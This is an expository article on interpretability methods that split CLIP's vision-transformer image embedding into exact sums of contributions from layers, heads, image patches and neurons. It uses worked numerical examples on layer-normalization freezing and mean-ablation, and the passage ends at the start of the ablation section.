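# How CLIP's image embedding splits into contributions from layers, attention heads and image patches

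## CLIP's image encoder and the idea of a direct effect

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI published in 2021, is a family of neural networks that turn pictures and text into vectors of the same length, so that a program can measure how well a caption fits a picture. The vector for a picture, called its image embedding, is a list of several hundred unlabelled numbers. Developers build classifiers, segmentation tools and image generators on these embeddings, mostly without knowing what each part of the network contributed to them. In *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) traced these contributions for the versions of CLIP whose image encoder is a vision transformer. They wrote the image embedding as a sum of vectors, each from a specific layer and, in the attention layers, from a specific head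 and image patch. They then compared those vectors with text.

### Matching pictures to captions

CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two together on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. At each training step the encoders process a batch of N pairs (32,768 in the original runs), which gives an N × N table of the similarity of every image to every text. Training raises the similarities of the N true pairs, which lie on the diagonal, and lowers the other N² − N. The loss function measures how well the similarities in each row identify the right text for an image, and how well those in each column identify the right image for a text. Nobody has to label the data, because the only supervision is the knowledge of which image came with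 which text (*Generative Models*, 2026).

The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, that is, their dot product divided by their lengths:

$$\mathrm{sim}(I,t)=\frac{e_I\cdot e_t}{\|e_I\|\,\|e_t\|}$$

Here $e_I$ is the embedding that the image encoder $M_{\text{image}}$ produces for image $I$, and $e_t$ is the embedding that the text encoder produces for text $t$. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

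This is enough to sort pictures into categories the network was not trained to recognise, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes each class name into a template such as "A photo of a {label}.", encodes the resulting sentences, and picks the class whose text embedding has the highest cosine with the image embedding. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, and the image embedding of a photo was (3, 4), while the text embeddings were (4, 3) for "dog", (5, 0) for "cat" and (−4, 3) for "teapot". All four vectors have length 5, so the cosines are 24/25 = 0.96, 15/25 = 0.6 and 0/25 = 0, and the user picks "dog". Zero-shot accuracy is the fraction of test images classified correctly this way.

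Radford and colleagues' best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard benchmark with 1,000 object classes. It matched the original ResNet-50, an older network trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled examples, without using any of those examples. CLIP's accuracy also depends on how the text is worded. Putting the class name in the template, instead of using the name alone, raised accuracy by 1.3 points, partly because a single word can be ambiguous. For example, ImageNet has separate classes for the bird and the machine called "crane". Using a text embedding to interpret part of an image embedding is sensitive to wording in the same way.

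### From patches to one vector

Radford and colleagues trained eight image encoders: five convolutional ResNets and three vision transformers. The vision transformer was then new. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) had applied the transformer, a design for processing sequences of words, to image patches with as few changes as possible.

In ViT-L/14, for example, the encoder cuts an image of 224 × 224 pixels into 256 patches of 14 × 14 pixels. It flattens the pixel values of each patch into a list and multiplies the list by a learned matrix, which gives a vector of 1,024 numbers called a token. The encoder adds a learned position vector to each token, because nothing else would mark where the patch was in the image. It also puts an extra token at the front, the class token, whose starting value is learned and therefore the same for every image. From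 here on there are 257 token positions, each with a vector of 1,024 numbers.

These vectors pass through 24 blocks, each consisting of an attention layer followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. The attention layer moves information between tokens, using 16 attention heads that work in parallel. For every token, a head computes weights over all 257 tokens, takes the weighted average of their vectors, and multiplies it by the head's own matrix. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patch showing an apple. The attention weights determine that information flows from that patch to the class token, and the matrix determines that the information is the redness. The MLP layer transforms each token separately.

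Neither layer overwrites the vectors it receives. Each adds its output to them. Writing $Z^{l}$ for the table of all token vectors after block $l$, the two updates are

$$\hat Z^{l}=Z^{l-1}+\mathrm{MSA}^{l}\big(\mathrm{LN}(Z^{l-1})\big)$$

$$Z^{l}=\hat Z^{l}+\mathrm{MLP}^{l}\big(\mathrm{LN}(\hat Z^{l})\big)$$

where MSA (multi-head self-attention) is the attention layer and LN is layer normalization, which rescales a token's vector before a layer takes it in. The normalization in these formulas acts on a copy that goes into the layer, so it leaves the running total alone. That running total, at each token position, is the residual stream.

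After the last block the encoder keeps only the class token. It normalizes this token's vector once more and multiplies it by a learned projection matrix $P$, which for ViT-L/14 shortens it from 1,024 numbers to 768:

$$M_{\text{image}}(I)=P\,\mathrm{LN}\big([Z^{L}]_{\text{cls}}\big)$$

where $L$ is the number of blocks. Two features of this design matter for what follows. The class token starts out the same for every image, and an MLP layer sees one token at a time, so everything the class token ends up holding about a particular picture must have come to it through attention.

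The other feature is that the last step, from the encoder to the shared space, is a linear map. Earlier contrastive methods had used a non-linear function there, but Radford and colleagues dropped it to simplify the model after seeing no difference in training efficiency. Because the map is linear, applying it to a sum gives the same result as applying it to each term and adding the results. The only remaining obstacle is the final layer normalization, whose divisor depends on the whole sum. Holding that divisor at its measured value removes the obstacle.

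### Direct and indirect effects

Each layer's addition is its direct contribution to the total. Removing a layer can change the total by a different amount, because later layers take the stream as input and their own additions can change too.

In a diagram with three components, A, B and the output, arrows run from A to the output, from A to B, and from B to the output. A could be the attention layer of block 10, B the MLP layer of block 15, and the output the final state of the class token. The direct effect of A follows the arrow from A to the output, because A's vector is added to the stream and is still there at the end. The indirect effect goes through B, which produces a different vector because its input contains A's vector.

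The terms "direct effect" and "indirect effect" come from the study of causation. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, illustrates them with a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which may also act on the disease. To find the drug's direct effect, one gives patients the drug but keeps their aspirin at the level they would have taken without it. To find the indirect effect, one withholds the drug but gives patients the aspirin they would have taken with it. Both experiments are easy to run in a network. One can change A's output while the rest of the network still receives B's old output (direct), or leave A alone and replace B's output with what B would have produced after the change (indirect). *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) applied this kind of analysis to the internals of language models in a study of gender bias.

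A direct effect generally depends on the level at which we hold everything else. In Pearl's example, if a patient uses aspirin only when treated and the drug works only together with aspirin, the drug has a direct effect when we hold aspirin at one tablet, but none when we hold it at zero. The residual stream avoids this dependence. If the output is $a+b$, changing $a$ to $a'$ shifts it by $a'-a$ whatever $b$ is. The total effect is also the sum of a direct effect, $a'-a$, and an indirect effect, $b'-b$. Both statements hold only if the divisor of the final layer normalization stays constant.

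Even with a clean split, the two effects can differ in size and even in sign. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, use a toy model with $y=x+f(x,u)$, where $u$ is the input, $x$ is what A produces (normally $x=u$) and $f$ is what B produces. In one version, B always cancels A, so with $u=5$ the output is 5 − 5 = 0, and after A is removed it is 0 + 0 = 0. In another version, B produces nothing while A works and 5 when A is missing, so the output is 5 either way. McGrath and colleagues call the first case erasure and the second self-repair. In both cases A has a direct effect of 5, but removing it doesn't change the output.

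They found both patterns in a language model with 7 billion parameters, which they tested on 1,209 factual prompts. The direct effect of a layer and the total effect of removing it agreed poorly except late in the network. Early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, changes in later layers restored about 70% of what the removal had taken away. The exact figure may not hold for CLIP, but CLIP shares the architecture that allows such compensation. The size of a layer's term in the sum is therefore weak evidence of how much the network depends on that layer.

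McGrath and colleagues point out that a component can have a direct effect only at the token position from which the network takes its output, which in CLIP is the class token. An MLP layer in ViT-L/14 acts on 257 tokens, but its direct effect includes only its output at the class token. Its output at the 256 patch tokens can reach the image embedding only through the attention layers of later blocks.

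### Where the method came from

Work on language models popularized the view of a transformer as a running sum. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) studied models with at most two layers and no MLP layers, and described the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. It also showed that an attention layer's output is a sum of contributions from its heads. Attention is usually described as stacking the results of all heads and multiplying the stack by one large matrix. Splitting that matrix into one block per head, multiplying each head's result by its block and adding the products gives the same output. Multiplying out the whole network in this way turns it into a sum of paths from input to output. The shortest, which the paper calls the direct path, skips every layer.

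A vector in the stream is hard to interpret by itself. Elhage and colleagues observe that rotating the stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would not change the model's behaviour, so the individual numbers have no fixed meaning. Interpreting them requires an outside reference, and the network's output step can serve as one. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies a language model's final output matrix to an intermediate state, as if the remaining layers were missing. This gives a score for every word in the vocabulary. McGrath and colleagues show that applying the same step to a single layer's output, with the normalization factor fixed, gives that layer's direct effect on the scores, relative to an output of zero.

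Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt combined the two ideas for CLIP in October 2023 and presented the work at ICLR in May 2024. In their method, the projection matrix $P$ replaces the language model's output matrix. The same three researchers make clear that the method comes from the logit lens in a later paper, *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (2024), where they label the direct effect "logit lens".

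CLIP suits the method better than an ordinary image classifier does. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) applies the logit lens to the class token of such a classifier and gets, at each layer, probabilities over a fixed list of classes. In CLIP, every term of the sum is in the same space as the text embeddings, so one can compare it with any phrase. In the earlier example, suppose the image embedding (3, 4) is the sum of two terms, (1, 3) and (2, 1). Their dot products with the "dog" vector (4, 3) are 13 and 11, which add up to the 24 found before. With the "cat" vector (5, 0) they are 5 and 10, which add up to 15. "Dog" therefore beats "cat" by 9 points, of which the first term contributes 8 and the second contributes 1. The cosine also divides by the length of the image embedding, but that length is the same for every class, so it doesn't change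 the ranking.

Such a number should be interpreted cautiously. CLIP's training compares captions with whole image embeddings, not with individual terms, so experiments are needed to tell whether a term close to "dog" has much to do with dogs. Image and text embeddings also tend to occupy separate regions of the shared space, and Gentile and colleagues correct for this offset before they match parts of the network with words.

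The approach also relies on the vision transformer's residual stream being linear from the first block to the last. A ResNet, as Elhage and colleagues note, applies non-linear functions to the stream itself. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) extends the approach to CLIP's ResNet encoders. It therefore starts from the attention-pooling layer at the end of the network and splits that layer's output over heads and token positions.

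## Writing one image's embedding as an exact sum

After its last block, CLIP's vision transformer holds a running total at the class token's position. To list the terms of that total for a given photo, one runs the encoder once and records every vector that a layer adds there. In ViT-L/14, the class token's vector after block 24 equals its vector after block 23 plus the outputs of block 24's attention layer and MLP layer. The same holds for block 23, block 22 and so on. Substituting these equations into each other, down to block 1, gives

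$$[Z^{L}]_{\text{cls}}=z+\sum_{l=1}^{L}a^{l}+\sum_{l=1}^{L}m^{l}$$

where $z$ is the initial class token, $a^{l}$ is what the attention layer of block $l$ adds to the class token, and $m^{l}$ is what the MLP layer adds.

This step involves no approximation. Each layer is a complicated non-linear function of its input, but the sum uses only the layer's output vector, so neither the non-linearity nor the layer normalizations at the layers' inputs make it inexact. Gandelsman and colleagues leave these normalizations out of their main derivation and restore them in an appendix, where the sum over layers keeps its form. However, the equation describes only one photo. For another photo, every term except $z$ is a new vector, and finding those vectors requires running the encoder again.

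Setting the final layer normalization aside for the moment, the projection matrix $P$ carries the sum over into the space that images share with text:

$$M_{\text{image}}(I)=Pz+\sum_{l=1}^{L}Pa^{l}+\sum_{l=1}^{L}Pm^{l}$$

For ViT-L/14 this makes 1 + 24 + 24 = 49 terms, each a vector of 768 numbers.

### Splitting an attention layer over heads and tokens

The 24 attention terms can be split much further. Let $\alpha_i^{l,h}$ be the attention weight that head $h$ of layer $l$ gives to token $i$ when it updates the class token, and let $W_{VO}^{l,h}$ be the head's own matrix. The matrix combines two learned steps: the value matrix, which extracts something from the token, and the output matrix, which puts the result back into the residual stream. One head therefore moves the following vector from token $i$ to the class token:

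$$x_i^{l,h}=\alpha_i^{l,h}\,W_{VO}^{l,h}\,\mathrm{LN}^{l}\big(z_i^{l-1}\big)$$

Here $z_i^{l-1}$ is the vector at position $i$ when it enters block $l$, and $\mathrm{LN}^{l}$ is the layer normalization at the attention layer's input. Adding these vectors over the 16 heads and 257 positions gives $a^{l}$.

This formula includes only the class token's own 257 attention weights. The weights a head computes for the patch tokens affect the embedding only indirectly.

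The weights depend non-linearly on the image. The head computes them with a softmax, which turns a list of comparison scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. The decomposition uses the resulting weights as measured numbers, so a term such as $x_i^{l,h}$ shows what a head moved from a token to the class token, but not why the head gave that token a large weight.

Multiplying by $P$ gives the basic unit of the decomposition, $c_{i,l,h}=Px_i^{l,h}$. It has three indices, for the position, the layer and the head, so all the units together form a three-dimensional table (a tensor) with a vector in every cell. Adding up the cells along some of the indices gives coarser contributions:

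$$c_{\text{head}}^{l,h}=\sum_{i}c_{i,l,h}\qquad c_{\text{layer}}^{l}=\sum_{h}\sum_{i}c_{i,l,h}\qquad c_{\text{token}}^{i}=\sum_{l}\sum_{h}c_{i,l,h}$$

These are three ways of grouping the same cells. Suppose an encoder had one attention layer with two heads and only two image patches, a face and a lawn, and suppose the dot products of the four cells with the text embedding for "dog" were these:

| | Face | Lawn | Head total |
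|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Head 2 | −2 | 4 | 2 |
| Patch total | 3 | 5 | 8 |

The layer contributes 8 to the score for "dog". If we group the contributions by head, most of the 8 comes from head 1. If we group them by patch, most of it comes from the lawn, even though the largest single cell in the table is head 1's contribution from the face. Head 2's contribution from the face is negative and cancels part of head 1's. Both groupings are correct, but either can hide a cancellation that the full table shows.

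In ViT-L/14, the table has 24 × 16 × 257 = 98,688 cells. With the 24 MLP terms and the initial token, the sum has 98,713 vectors of 768 numbers each, or about 76 million numbers in total. Researchers therefore mostly work with coarser contributions from each of the 384 heads, 257 positions or 24 layers. Much of Gandelsman and colleagues' study concerns the 64 heads in the last four attention layers. They number the layers from 0, so "L23" is the last layer.

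Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi point out in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) that the index $i$ refers to a token at the component's input, not to a patch of the original image. By a late layer, the token that started as a piece of lawn has taken in information from many other patches. The formula gives the correct contribution from each position, but experiments on the heatmaps are needed to determine how closely a position still corresponds to its patch.

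This table keeps the MLP terms whole. Splitting them by neuron is equally simple, since an MLP layer's output is a constant plus a sum of fixed vectors, one per neuron, each multiplied by that neuron's activation. Gandelsman and colleagues write out this split in their later paper on neurons, which focuses on a different route from the neurons to the embedding.

### Freezing the final layer normalization

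The final layer normalization stands between the running total and $P$. Let $x$ be the class token's vector after the last block. The normalization is

$$\mathrm{LN}(x)=\gamma\odot\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^{2}+\epsilon}}+\beta$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the 1,024 numbers in $x$, $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and $\odot$ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry. The vectors $\gamma$ (the scale) and $\beta$ (the shift) come from training and are the same for all images. With $s=\sqrt{\sigma^{2}+\epsilon}$, the formula can be rearranged as

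$$\mathrm{LN}(x)=\frac{\gamma}{s}\odot x+\Big(\beta-\frac{\mu\gamma}{s}\Big)$$

In this form, the normalization multiplies $x$ by one vector and adds another. If $s$ and $\mu$ were constants, the multiplication would distribute over the terms of $x$, and every layer, head and token would get its own share.

The mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ depend on all the terms of $x$ together. A head that adds a large vector usually raises $\sigma$, which shrinks what every other component contributes. Gandelsman and colleagues therefore measure $\mu$ and $\sigma$ while the encoder processes the image, then treat the measured values as fixed (the frozen scale).

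They absorb the multiplication into the projection matrix, replacing $P$ with $P'=P\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma/s)$, where $\mathrm{diag}(\gamma/s)$ is the diagonal matrix whose diagonal entries are those of $\gamma/s$. Only the factor $1/s$ in $P'$ changes from image to image, so the initial token's term $P'z$ always points in the same direction and varies only in length.

What remains is the vector $P(\beta-\mu\gamma/s)$, which the encoder adds once and which belongs to no particular layer. Gandelsman and colleagues split it equally among the attention terms. For ViT-L/14, the complete unit is

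$$c_{i,l,h}=P'x_i^{l,h}+\frac{1}{98{,}688}\,P\Big(\beta-\frac{\mu\gamma}{s}\Big)$$

and the embedding is

$$M_{\text{image}}(I)=P'z+\sum_{l}P'm^{l}+\sum_{i,l,h}c_{i,l,h}$$

The two sides are equal except for rounding errors. Adding up the units by head gives each head 1/384 of the leftover vector, and adding them up by token position gives each position 1/257. The MLP layers and the initial token receive none of it.

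### Conventions for the constant part

No component of the network performs this equal split. It is a bookkeeping convention, and other conventions give sums that are just as exact.

The main alternative uses the fact that the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. Instead of measuring one mean for the whole vector and dividing it up, one can subtract from each term the mean of its own numbers. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, do this by writing the subtraction as multiplication by a centring matrix,

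$$C=I-\tfrac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}$$

where $d$ is the number of entries, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. Multiplying a vector by $C$ subtracts its mean from every entry. Since this is a linear operation, it can act on every term separately. Only the learned shift $\beta$ is then left to distribute.

A small example shows the difference. Suppose the class token has four numbers and the encoder has one attention term and one MLP term:

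- attention: $a=(3,1,-3,-1)$
- MLP: $m=(0,2,0,-2)$
- initial token: $z=(1,1,1,1)$

Suppose the learned scale is 1 for every entry, the projection leaves vectors unchanged, the learned shift is $(0,\,0.7,\,0,\,0)$, and we ignore $\epsilon$. The three vectors sum to $(4,4,-2,-2)$, which has mean 1. Subtracting the mean leaves $(3,3,-3,-3)$, which has standard deviation 3. Dividing by 3 gives $(1,1,-1,-1)$, and adding the shift gives the output $(1,\,1.7,\,-1,\,-1)$.

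With the scale frozen, we divide each term by 3. Gandelsman and colleagues' convention adds the whole constant part to $a$, the only attention term. This constant is the shift minus 1/3 in every entry, or about $(-0.33,\,0.37,\,-0.33,\,-0.33)$. Under the alternative, we subtract each term's own mean before dividing (0 for $a$, 0 for $m$ and 1 for $z$) and add only the shift to $a$.

| Term | Before normalization | Share with the constant split among attention terms | Share with the mean taken term by term |
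|---|---|---|---|
| Attention $a$ | (3, 1, −3, −1) | (0.67, 0.70, −1.33, −0.67) | (1.00, 1.03, −1.00, −0.33) |
| MLP $m$ | (0, 2, 0, −2) | (0, 0.67, 0, −0.67) | (0, 0.67, 0, −0.67) |
| Initial token $z$ | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| Sum | (4, 4, −2, −2) | (1, 1.7, −1, −1) | (1, 1.7, −1, −1) |

The last two columns have the same sum but show different contributions from the initial token. The token's entries are all equal, and layer normalization removes such vectors, so the token contributes nothing under the term-by-term convention. Under the equal split, it contributes 0.33 to every entry, and the attention term includes an offsetting −0.33.

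The choice can change how a text score is divided among the terms. Take a text embedding $(1,1,0,0)$, whose dot product with the output is 2.7. With the constant split among attention terms, $a$ contributes 1.37, $m$ 0.67 and $z$ 0.67. With the mean taken term by term, $a$ contributes 2.03, $m$ 0.67 and $z$ nothing. Attention accounts for 51% of the score under the first convention and 75% under the second. For the text embedding $(1,0,-1,0)$, the score is 2, and all of it comes from $a$ under both conventions.

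The reason is that the two conventions differ only along one direction. If a term has mean $\mu_k$ and receives a fraction $w_k$ of the constant part, switching from the equal split to the term-by-term mean changes its share by

$$\frac{w_k\mu-\mu_k}{s}\,P\gamma$$

The fraction and the means are numbers, so every change is a multiple of the fixed vector $P\gamma$. In the example, $P\gamma$ is $(1,1,1,1)$, and its dot product is 2 with $(1,1,0,0)$ and 0 with $(1,0,-1,0)$. The convention affects how much a head favours "dog" over "cat" only to the extent that the difference between the two text embeddings has a component along $P\gamma$.

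The equal split is harmless for many uses. It adds the same vector to every head, so it can't change which of two heads scores higher for a given text, and the same is true of two token positions. It matters more when one compares the attention terms as a group with the MLP terms or the initial token, or interprets the absolute size or sign of a small contribution.

A later variant, from *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2025), spreads the constant part equally over every term, including the MLP layers and the initial token. In the example, each of the three terms would receive a third of it, and the initial token's share would become about $(0.22,\,0.46,\,0.22,\,0.22)$, which is a third answer for the same flat vector. To get one vector per patch, Peng and colleagues also replace the MLP and initial-token terms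 with averages over a batch of images and divide the result equally among the patches. The patch vectors then sum only approximately to the image's embedding, because the averages replace its actual MLP terms.

Peng and colleagues describe the constant part as independent of the image, and conclude that the shift changes neither cosine similarities nor classifications. The conclusion is right if it refers to moving the constant from one term to another, since the total stays the same. But the constant part does depend partly on the image. The shift $\beta$ is the same for all images, but $\mu$ and $s$ come from each image, so the constant part also contains a multiple of $P\gamma$ that varies between images.

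In the later neuron paper, Gandelsman and colleagues split the constant equally among neurons. They observe that most of these additions are constant biases, which cancel when one subtracts an average over many images. The same distinction qualifies this observation, because the part from $\beta$ cancels completely, while the part from the mean cancels only to the extent that $\mu/s$ is similar across images.

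Like the final normalization, the linear steps inside an attention layer can add constants. These are learned biases, which the compact formula with $W_{VO}$ leaves out. Balasubramanian and colleagues include them by adding the value bias to each token before applying the attention weights, so each token's contribution includes that bias scaled by its attention weight. The output bias is added after the heads are combined, and they divide it equally among all the contributions that pass through that step.

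They also automated the procedure, because deriving the sum by hand for every new architecture is laborious. Their algorithm, RepDecompose, starts from the finished image representation and works backwards through the record of operations that produced it. At an addition it follows both branches. At a linear operation it applies the operation to each contribution separately. At a non-linear operation it stops and keeps the vector it has reached as one term. The final normalization would stop it immediately, so it uses what Balasubramanian and colleagues call a linearized layer normalization,

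$$x_k\;\mapsto\;\frac{1}{\sigma}\Big(x_k-\frac{\mu}{n}\Big)$$

where $x_k$ is one of $n$ contributions. With this they decomposed five vision models besides CLIP, including Swin and MaxViT, whose attention works within windows or grids of the image.

### Why freezing differs from a Taylor expansion

"Linearized" is misleading here. In calculus, linearizing a function usually means replacing it near a point with its first-order Taylor approximation. Freezing is a different operation and gives different numbers.

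Swish, an activation function in some language models, illustrates the difference between freezing a factor and taking the tangent. It multiplies $x$ by $\mathrm{sigmoid}(x)$, which lies between 0 and 1. At $x=2$ the sigmoid is 0.88 and Swish is 1.76. Freezing the sigmoid gives a straight line through the origin with slope 0.88, and multiplying this slope by the input gives the correct output, 0.88 × 2 = 1.76. The tangent at the same point has slope 1.09, because the sigmoid also grows as $x$ grows. The tangent better predicts how the output changes when $x$ changes slightly, but multiplying its slope by the input gives 2.18 instead of 1.76.

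If we compute the derivative of layer normalization at a vector and apply it to that same vector, we get zero, so the derivative accounts for none of the output. This happens because stretching the input doesn't change the output, which means the rate of change in that direction is zero. For instance, doubling the vector $(4,4,-2,-2)$ from the example gives $(8,8,-4,-4)$, with mean 2 and standard deviation 6, and the normalized result is still $(1,1,-1,-1)$.

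The formula for the derivative shows where everything goes. With a learned scale of 1 and a negligible $\epsilon$, the derivative is the matrix

$$J=\frac{1}{\sigma}\big(I-uu^{\top}\big)C$$

where $u$ is the centred input $Cx$ divided by its length. The factor $I-uu^{\top}$ deletes whatever lies along $u$. Since $Cx$ lies entirely along $u$, nothing is left of it, and $Jx=0$.

*Observable Propagation* (2023), a study of language models, gives an equivalent formula but then drops both $C$ and the factor $I-uu^{\top}$. Its reason is that each removes only one direction from a space with hundreds of dimensions, so an arbitrary vector loses very little. This leaves essentially division by a fixed scale. The simplification is reasonable for an arbitrary vector, but it fails for the input itself, because everything that matters about the input lies in one of the removed directions.

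Applying $J$ to each term in the example gives the Taylor shares:

- attention: $Ja=(0.33,\,-0.33,\,-0.33,\,0.33)$
- MLP: $Jm=(-0.33,\,0.33,\,0.33,\,-0.33)$
- initial token: $Jz=(0,\,0,\,0,\,0)$

These shares add up to zero, not to $(1,\,1.7,\,-1,\,-1)$, so they don't divide up the embedding. The attention and MLP terms appear as exact opposites, even though both help to produce the output. The shares measure how the output would change if one term were slightly larger. Enlarging $a$ by 1% tilts the vector towards $a$ and away from $m$, and enlarging $m$ by 1% has the opposite effect.

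Ali and colleagues identified the same problem in a popular way of explaining predictions, which multiplies each input by the derivative of the output with respect to it. They wanted the resulting scores to add up to the output, a property they call conservation. They proved that when such scores pass back through a layer normalization, the fraction of the total that survives is

$$1-\frac{\sigma^{2}}{\epsilon+\sigma^{2}}=\frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon+\sigma^{2}}$$

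With the example's variance of 9 and $\epsilon=0.00001$, about one part in 900,000 is left. Attention also breaks conservation, because changing a token changes both the attention weights and the vector they multiply. Their remedy is to treat the attention weights and the normalization's divisor as constants when computing derivatives. In software, this takes one instruction at each place, telling the program to use the measured value without differentiating it. CLIP's decomposition also treats the attention weights and the final divisor as constants.

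Golden (2025) went much further in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, freezing every normalization, every set of attention weights and the non-linear part of every activation function in several families of language models. Each model then became a set of matrices, one for each input token. Multiplying the tokens' starting vectors by these matrices and adding the results reproduced the model's output with a relative error of about one in a million. The ordinary derivative, computed without freezing, didn't reproduce it. Golden found this contrast in Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models for the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the". Each set of matrices is valid only for one input, and even a nearby input requires new ones.

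Golden's result shows that entire language models with billions of parameters can be written as an exact linear system at a given input, so exactness alone isn't strong evidence that a decomposition explains how a network works. Any function of the form "something times $x$" can be written this way. For CLIP, checking that the terms add up to the embedding is a good test for programming errors, but it doesn't show whether the terms are meaningful units or what would happen if one were removed. Removing a term also changes the true standard deviation, while the frozen scale stays the same. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* describes the same mismatch in language models, where researchers usually normalize individual components with values from the original run.

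An advantage of CLIP's sum over Golden's is that it freezes very little. Splitting the embedding among layers requires freezing only the mean and standard deviation of a single vector, and splitting it into heads and tokens also requires freezing the attention weights. Everything else in the encoder keeps its ordinary non-linear behaviour inside the terms.

### Dividing by the embedding's length

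One more division follows when CLIP compares the embedding with a text, because the cosine also depends on the lengths of the two vectors. If $c_k$ stands for any of the terms and $t$ for a text embedding, then

$$\mathrm{sim}(I,t)=\sum_k\frac{\langle c_k,t\rangle}{\|M_{\text{image}}(I)\|\,\|t\|}$$

The length $\|M_{\text{image}}(I)\|$ depends on all the terms at once, like the standard deviation, so it is a second frozen scale. In the example, the output $(1,\,1.7,\,-1,\,-1)$ has length 2.43 and the text embedding $(1,1,0,0)$ has length 1.41, so their cosine is 2.7 / (2.43 × 1.41) = 0.79. When the constant is split among the attention terms, $a$ contributes 0.40 to the cosine, and $m$ and $z$ contribute about 0.19 each.

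The length of an image's embedding doesn't affect how the classes rank for that image, but it can affect comparisons between images. If a head has a dot product of 2 with "dog" in two photos, but one photo's embedding is twice as long, the head contributes half as much to the cosine in that photo. Anyone who ranks photos by a head's contribution has to decide whether to divide by the length first. Anyone who adds up only some of the terms and uses the result as an embedding, as Peng and colleagues do with patches, has to rescale that partial sum by its own length.

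### An encoder that blocks the full sum

CLIP's ResNet encoders apply a ReLU, a non-linear function that replaces negative numbers with zero, to the running total after every addition. This prevents the total from being unrolled into a sum of the blocks' separate contributions. For example, if one entry of the total is 3 and a block adds −5, the ReLU turns the resulting −2 into 0. Applying the ReLU to 3 and −5 separately would give 3 and 0, which sum to 3.

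Freezing could get around this too. For a given image, each ReLU either passes a number on or sets it to zero, so one could record which numbers it passed and treat that pattern as fixed. Golden cites earlier work that analysed image-denoising networks with ReLUs in this way. But this would mean freezing a separate on-off switch for every number after every block, whereas CLIP's vision transformer needs only one frozen mean and one frozen standard deviation. Each early term would have to pass through a long series of switches that the other terms helped to set, so the result could hardly be called a direct effect.

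In *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, from September 2025, Edmund Bu and Yossi Gandelsman chose to decompose only the end of the network, after the last ReLU. The final convolutional block produces a grid of locations, with a list of numbers at each. They call each entry in the list a neuron. An attention-pooling layer then turns the grid into the image embedding. It forms a class token by averaging the vectors at all locations, adds position vectors, and runs a single attention layer that returns only the class token's output. The formula for this layer has the familiar shape, but one can split it further by neuron:

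$$M_{\text{image}}(I)=\sum_{n}\sum_{h}\sum_{i}\alpha_i^{h}\,z_{i,n}\,w^{n,h}$$

Here $z_{i,n}$ is the activation of neuron $n$ at position $i$ (with the position vector included), $\alpha_i^{h}$ is the attention weight of head $h$, and $w^{n,h}$ is the row of the head's matrix for neuron $n$. No layer normalization follows, so only the attention weights need to be held fixed. Summing over positions gives one contribution for each neuron-head pair.

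In this formula, $w^{n,h}$ is a fixed vector, and everything that depends on the image is a number. The image can therefore change only the length and sign of a pair's contribution. Bu and Gandelsman confirmed this on RN50x16, one of OpenAI's larger ResNet encoders. When they approximated each pair's contribution with a single direction, zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 70.7%. The formula already implies this result, so it checks the algebra more than it reveals something about CLIP. A neuron's total contribution mixes one direction per head, and approximating it with a single direction lowered accuracy to 66.9%. With four directions per neuron, accuracy was 70.0%.

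Only the images a neuron-head pair contributes to most can show whether it stands for anything recognisable. Neuron 624 contributes most to images of butterflies. Paired with head 21, it contributes most to images of clothing with butterflies on it. That pair's strongest examples also include other images, so even this fine split doesn't isolate one concept per term.

The formula also doesn't show how many of the pairs matter. Bu and Gandelsman ranked them by how large their contributions become on 1,000 ImageNet images and kept the top 20%. They mean-ablated the remaining 80%, replacing each of those contributions with its average over the images. Accuracy fell by only about 5%. Keeping the top 10% of whole neurons gave an accuracy nearly 38% below that from keeping the top 10% of pairs. The ablation shows that the image-to-image variation in the other 80% of pairs has little direct influence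 on which ImageNet class CLIP picks. It doesn't show that the network could do without those pairs, because their averages stay in the sum.

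## Averaging out whole layers to see which ones matter

Splitting ViT-L/14's image embedding by layer gives 49 terms but doesn't show which ones matter most. To find out which terms CLIP relies on to recognise objects, Gandelsman and colleagues used mean-ablation, replacing chosen terms with their averages over a large set of images and measuring how far zero-shot accuracy fell.

### Replacing terms after the encoder has finished

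One first runs the unmodified encoder on every image in the set and records all the terms. Averaging each term over the images gives one fixed vector per term, $\bar c_k$. For a chosen group of terms $S$, one then subtracts each image's own terms and adds the averages:

$$\tilde M(I)=M_{\text{image}}(I)-\sum_{k\in S}\big(c_k(I)-\bar c_k\big)$$

The last step is to classify the images again, comparing the new vectors $\tilde M(I)$ with the same text embeddings as before.

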